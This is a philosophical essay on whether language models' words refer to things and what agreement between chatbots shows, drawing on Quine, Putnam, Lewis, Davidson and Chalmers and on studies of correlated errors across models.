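A linguistic idealist can accept all the measurements. On Arai and Tsugawa's view, a language model's words have meaning because of their place in a practice of making and challenging claims. This view doesn't imply that language models and image models should represent ducks differently. The people in that practice look at ducks, and what they see affects what they say, so it isn't surprising if the pattern in their words resembles the pattern in their photographs. An idealist can say this explains where the model's pattern came from and still hold that the meaning of its words depends only on how speakers use them.

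The agreement does weaken the case for this position. Arai and Tsugawa's argument that text-only models are cut off from the world is most convincing if text could have any pattern, as the apple example suggests. If the pattern in ordinary text regularly matches one that a camera can record independently, something other than text constrains the text. An idealist who accepts this can no longer claim that the world has no influence on what models learn, only make a claim about what meaning consists in.

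This remaining claim is part of the older dispute between conceptual-role theories and externalism, and comparisons between models are unlikely to settle it. It matters most when the way people use a statement doesn't match the facts. Suppose that every source gives Lake Baikal's maximum depth as 1,642 metres, but all the surveyors missed a trench that goes down another 50 metres, and nobody will ever find it. A realist would say that a chatbot that prints "1,642 metres" has printed something false. Someone who holds the consensus theory can call the statement mistaken if a later survey would lead people to withdraw it, but what that survey would find depends on the trench. If truth depends only on what people actually come to accept, the statement is true, whether a chatbot prints it or a geography teacher tells it to her class.

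These experiments are less of a problem for an idealist like Berkeley, who denied that there was a material world behind experience but accepted that experience was orderly. Photographs of ducks and echo sounder readings are part of that order. If an image model and a language model agree about ducks, he could say that both have learned how experiences go together. Chalmers would add that the models would agree in the same way in a lifelong simulation, where the ducks would be made of bits. An experiment could show that a language model has learned about more than language. Realism also claims that the world it has learned about doesn't depend on any observer, which the experiment couldn't test because photographs and soundings would look the same either way.

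## What agreement between two systems shows about shared reference

An image model and a language model agree about ducks only in the sense that they arrange their representations of ducks similarly. Two chatbots, or a chatbot and a teacher, can agree in the more familiar sense of accepting the same sentences. If both accept "Lake Baikal is the deepest lake", their agreement alone doesn't show that they mean the same lake or that the claim is probably true.

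### The word "gavagai"

In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a language unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit hops past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tries the word on other occasions. The speaker accepts it whenever a rabbit is in view and rejects it otherwise.

But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its attached parts and a short stage of its life, and "gavagai" might apply to any of these. According to the encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman*, the linguist could settle the matter only with questions such as "Is this the same rabbit as that?" She can't ask this until she has translated the word for "same".

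Suppose a linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and asks a speaker of an unfamiliar language whether this gavagai "is the same as" that one, using a phrase she guesses has that meaning. The speaker says yes. That answer is correct if "gavagai" means "rabbit" and her guess was right. It is also correct if "gavagai" means "attached rabbit part" and the phrase means "belongs to the same animal as". If she points to two different rabbits, the speaker should say no under either interpretation.

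Quine called the general problem the indeterminacy of translation. As EBSCO's *Word and Object by Willard Van Orman Quine* explains, two systems of translation can both fit everything that speakers are disposed to say without being equivalent. Quine thought there was no fact about which system is right, not even one the linguist could never discover.

Quine thought that even when two neighbours both speak English, there is a question about what each other's words refer to. Everything your neighbour says about rabbits would fit the theory that her word "rabbit" applies to attached rabbit parts, as long as you reinterpreted her other words to match. If he is right, the same question arises when a chatbot prints "rabbit", even though we don't need to translate the word.

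### Moving the names of three cities

Putnam's permutation argument shows how to reinterpret a whole language without changing which sentences are true. In a version with only three cities, let "Paris" refer to Rome, "Rome" to Lima, and "Lima" to Paris. If nothing else changed, "Lima is in Europe" would become true. So we also let "is in Europe", which ordinarily applies to Paris and Rome, apply instead to Rome and Lima, the cities that "Paris" and "Rome" now refer to.

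| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in Europe" | True, since Paris is one of Paris and Rome | True, since Rome is one of Rome and Lima |
| "Rome is in Europe" | True, since Rome is one of Paris and Rome | True, since Lima is one of Rome and Lima |
| "Lima is in Europe" | False, since Lima is neither Paris nor Rome | False, since Paris is neither Rome nor Lima |

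The same method works for any predicate. Write s(x) for the city that the name of x has moved to, so that s(Paris) = Rome. If a predicate F ordinarily applies to x, let it now apply to s(x). No two names move to the same city, so for any city *a*:

s(a) is one of the shifted Fs if and only if a is one of the ordinary Fs

Words for relations change reference too. "Rome is north of Lima" stays true because "is north of" now holds between Lima and Paris, among others. "Exactly two of the three cities are in Europe" stays true because "in Europe" still applies to two cities. Sentences built with "not" or "and" also keep their truth values, which depend only on the truth values of their parts.

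Two chatbots could therefore agree on every sentence about these cities, or even every sentence in the language, and we could still interpret one in the ordinary way and the other in the shifted way. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* describes a version in which "cat" applies to cherries. Azzouni concludes that fixing which sentences are true can do little by itself to fix reference. Representational alignment has the same limitation, since two models can have the same neighbours for "Paris" whichever city the word refers to.

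Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to cherries, and he took this result to refute what he called metaphysical realism. *Einleitung* (Müller 1993) summarises this as the view that the world consists of a fixed set of mind-independent objects, that only one description of it is true and complete, and that truth is a correspondence between words and things. Putnam argued that there are too many correspondences, and that nothing in the metaphysical realist's picture singles out the right one.

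### What could rule out the shift

An externalist will answer that "Paris" refers to Paris because the people who introduced the name were dealing with that city, and later speakers got it from them. Putnam had helped to develop this kind of theory, but he came to think that it only adds another sentence to reinterpret. If "were dealing with" links the people who introduced "Paris" to Rome, then "'Paris' refers to the city those people were dealing with" comes out true, and "Paris" still refers to Rome. Any explanation of which interpretation we meant would also have several interpretations. According to Müller, Putnam concluded that the realist needs a "metaphysical glue" that attaches words to things by magic.

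The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that a causal theorist claims the causes themselves connect words to things, not that words refer to whatever makes a certain sentence about causes true. In the same way, a rope keeps a boat tied to the quay however we reinterpret the word "rope". This seems right, but the causal theorist still has to say which causes matter. Müller reports that Putnam had already argued in 1982 that the notion of a cause that explains something isn't purely physical. A mapmaker, a printer and the city of Paris all helped to cause a pupil's use of "Paris", and physics doesn't determine which of them explains it.

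Lewis's own solution was that some things are more natural candidates for reference than others and that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural ones. This doesn't help with a single name, since Rome is just as natural a thing to name as Paris. But it counts against the shifted interpretation as a whole, which makes almost every predicate unnatural. For example, "is in Europe" ordinarily applies to cities that share a location, but on the shifted interpretation it applies to Rome and Lima, which are grouped together only because we moved the names. Lewis's solution would also favour rabbits over attached rabbit parts.

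Under Davidson's principle of charity, interpreters assume that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent. This would rule out a shift in the names alone, because the teacher would then be wrong about where almost everything is. It can't rule out the full shift, which leaves her right exactly as often as before. Watching her point doesn't help, because if she stands under the Eiffel Tower and says "This is Paris", her statement stays true on the shifted interpretation as long as "this" also refers to Rome. Davidson accepted this result and compared the choice between such interpretations to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which use different numbers for the same temperatures.

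None of this gives us a special reason to doubt that chatbots refer to things, because the argument applies equally to two teachers. If a causal history rules out the shift for people, it also rules it out for a chatbot that Mandelkern and Linzen would count as a member of our speech community. Lewis's natural candidates are equally natural whoever is speaking. If a teacher and a chatbot both defer to their community on what "Paris" means, then any reinterpretation of the community's word changes what both of them mean in the same way. They would share a reference even if, as Quine thought, nothing determined exactly what it was.

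### Three objects or seven

Two speakers can also refer to the same things and disagree about what else exists. In an example that Putnam used from the 1980s onwards, a tiny world contains three individuals: x₁, x₂ and x₃. Most people would say that it contains three objects. But some Polish logicians held that any two things together make up a further thing, their sum. Someone who accepts this will count seven objects:

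- three individuals: x₁, x₂ and x₃
- three sums of two individuals: x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃
- one sum of all three: x₁ + x₂ + x₃

With *n* individuals the total is 2ⁿ − 1, so ten individuals would give 1,023 objects.

The two people can agree about which individual is x₁ and what it is like, so they don't differ over the reference of "x₁". They differ over what there is. Putnam thought that neither count was the uniquely correct one, a view he called conceptual relativity. A metaphysical realist can reply that either there are sums of individuals or there aren't, so one of the two people has miscounted. According to Dahlberg's *Diagnosing Verbal Disputes* (2016), Eli Hirsch argues that in many disputes of this kind, the most charitable interpretation makes each side right in its own language. On this view, "There are three objects" and "There are seven objects" don't contradict each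 other, because the speakers use "object" or "there are" differently.

Conceptual relativity need not mean that everything is up to us. Müller describes how Putnam distinguished whether something is a star from which stars belong to the Big Dipper. People settled by convention which stars belong, but no convention could turn a planet into a star.

Agreement on sentences can hide a disagreement about what exists. Suppose two mathematics teachers accept the same arithmetic, including "There is a prime number between 8 and 12", and so mark every pupil's homework the same way. One thinks that numbers exist, although they have no location and nobody made them. The other thinks that there are no numbers and that arithmetic is a useful story, in which there is a prime number between 8 and 12 just as there is a detective in Baker Street in the Sherlock Holmes stories.

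Quine held that a theory is committed to whatever must exist for the theory to be true. The sentence about a prime number, taken literally, is true only if at least one number exists, so anyone who accepts it that way is committed to numbers. The second teacher avoids the commitment because she doesn't accept the sentence literally. When two chatbots get the same marks in arithmetic, their answers don't show whether either is committed to numbers, or whether the question even makes sense for them. Asking them "Do numbers exist?" may not settle this, because they might give the same answer but accept it in different ways.

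### Models that make the same mistakes

People who consult two chatbots usually assume they know what the answer means and want to know if it is true. How much the second chatbot helps depends on how often both are wrong on the same questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one. If models picked wrong options at random, the figures would be about 13% and 33%. Models from the same company matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

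Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with 130 models. They had to correct for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by being right. If each is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement. A standard correction, which Goel and colleagues extended to cover different wrong answers and how sure the models were, is:

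similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If these two models actually agreed on 91% of the questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

These models are now old, but newer ones share mistakes too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 would mean that they always erred together. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, a rough measure of how many independent judges they are worth is:

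n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the three judges, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The figure measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate a majority vote will be.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. People also share errors, but perhaps less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast the answers to 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

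Models make the same mistakes more often in some subjects than in others. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had several models from different companies solve the same problems separately. All the models gave the same wrong answer on none of 60 problems from a mathematics competition, 3% of a set of graduate science questions, and 14% of a broader test with ten options per question. The answer format probably explains part of the difference. Answers in the mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely give the same one.

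A shared mistake doesn't always come from shared training text. One wrong option may be tempting, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it studied got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test. But faulty keys can't explain all shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied questions that call for a rough numerical estimate and found that removing those with a suspect answer changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. Hossain and colleagues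 say that their experiment doesn't identify why the strongest judges err together.

### What a second opinion adds

Suppose two sources are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and both say yes. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is 0.81 / 0.82, or about 99%. If one source copies the other, they always agree, so the chance stays at 90%.

We can work out a case in between by borrowing the correlation of 0.56 from Hossain and colleagues. With an error rate of 10%, the chance that both sources are wrong is:

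0.1 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.06

| | Independent sources | Error correlation of 0.56 | One copies the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| They disagree | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| Chance of being right when they agree | 99% | 93% | 90% |

On these assumptions, agreement from a second chatbot reduces the chance of error from 10% to about 7%, whereas agreement from an independent source would reduce it to about 1%. A user who gets the same answer from a third and a fourth chatbot will probably feel much more confident than she should.

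### One source for the name, two for the fact

When two models make the same odd mistake, that is some evidence that they learned from the same writing. If they did, their agreement is a poor way to check a fact. For example, if two chatbots give the depth of Lake Baikal as 1,642 metres because hundreds of websites repeat a single survey, their agreement shows that they reproduced the figure correctly but adds nothing to the survey's evidence.

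For an externalist, the same shared writing supports the conclusion that two chatbots refer to the same things. "Lake Baikal" refers to one lake in both chatbots' answers because both got the name from texts that trace back to that lake. But the shared writing also weakens the case that they are right about the lake. Shared mistakes can't establish by themselves that the chatbots mean the same lake, because anyone who counts two answers as the same mistake has already interpreted both in the same way.

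A chatbot trained only on text from Twin Earth would also print "Lake Baikal is the deepest lake". Its errors would be as independent of our chatbot's as possible, since the two share no training text. But its output doesn't corroborate our chatbot's claim about the lake in Siberia, because its sentence is about a different lake.

A name and the information about what it refers to can come from different sources. Two surveyors may have learned the name "Baikal" from the same school atlas, then measured the lake's depth in different years with different instruments. The atlas ensures that they are talking about the same lake, and their separate measurements make their agreement good evidence of its depth. For two chatbots' agreement to be equally good evidence, at least one would need information that didn't come from the writing they share, such as a new echo sounder reading.

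The same distinction explains why speakers can share a reference when they agree on very little. Müller uses the example of Niels Bohr, who had a partly mistaken theory of electrons in 1911. If "electron" referred only to things that fitted his theory exactly, Bohr was talking about nothing, and later physicists changed the subject rather than correcting him. Putnam's early theory avoids this by tracing Bohr's word back to the situations in which scientists introduced it. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam connects this continuity of reference to the convergence of scientific theories, in which older theories often survive as special cases of newer ones. He describes realism as partly an empirical theory that explains this convergence. The explanation works well for physicists who run new experiments, but it is much less convincing for AI models that converge after training on the same textbooks.

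### Testing for merely verbal agreement

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, discusses a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west. He doesn't if it means being in front of it, then on one side, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. People who argue about this agree on where the man and the squirrel are. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what a word means.

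He proposes a test that doesn't require a definition of the word:

1. Ban the word that may be causing the trouble.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth would help to settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. If there isn't, it is probably verbal.

Some words may be too basic for this test, because once we ban them we can't state the disagreement any other way. Chalmers's example is a language whose only moral word is "good". "Exist" may be such a word in English. If so, the test can't show whether the two mathematics teachers disagree about anything more than words.

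Chalmers notes that agreement can be merely verbal too, when people accept the same sentence only because they understand a word in it differently. We can adapt his test to detect this. Suppose a pupil and an engineer both accept "The chatbot believes that Lake Baikal is the deepest lake." We ban "believes" and similar words, and ask what else they accept. Both say the chatbot will usually name Baikal if someone asks. The pupil adds that it has an opinion it will remember tomorrow, and perhaps that it feels sure. The engineer denies both. They agreed on the original sentence because the engineer meant something like Schwitzgebel's belief\* and the pupil meant human belief.

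A difference of this kind might come from the pupil being wrong about the chatbot's memory rather than from the banned word. So we also need to describe a case in full and see whether both people still apply the word. Suppose the engineer tells the pupil that the chatbot keeps nothing from one conversation to the next and feels nothing. If the pupil says "Then it doesn't really believe it", the two of them understood "believes" differently. If she says "It still believes it, then", she was only mistaken about the facts.

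The test would also be useful when models label things for us. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models and a group of people chose from the same set of labels to explain pupils' mistakes in mathematics lessons. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the people's agreed labels. The models may have misread the pupils in the same way, or they may have applied the labels to different kinds of mistake than the people did. If one label was "careless", researchers could ban the word and ask whether a pupil would notice her mistake if told to look again. If the models and the people agreed that she would, but only the people called her careless, the difference would lie in how they used the label. A model and a teacher might also both call her careless but predict different behaviour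 from her.

The test shows how speakers understand a word, which isn't always the same as what the word refers to. Chalmers imagines a version of the squirrel story in which both sides use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it. Their words have the same meaning and one side is wrong, but the dispute is still verbal because it comes from misunderstanding the phrase. The test can likewise show that a chatbot and a teacher understand "believe" differently even if, as Burge would say, both use the word for the same state. It would reveal no difference between the two Oscars, although their word "water" refers to different liquids.
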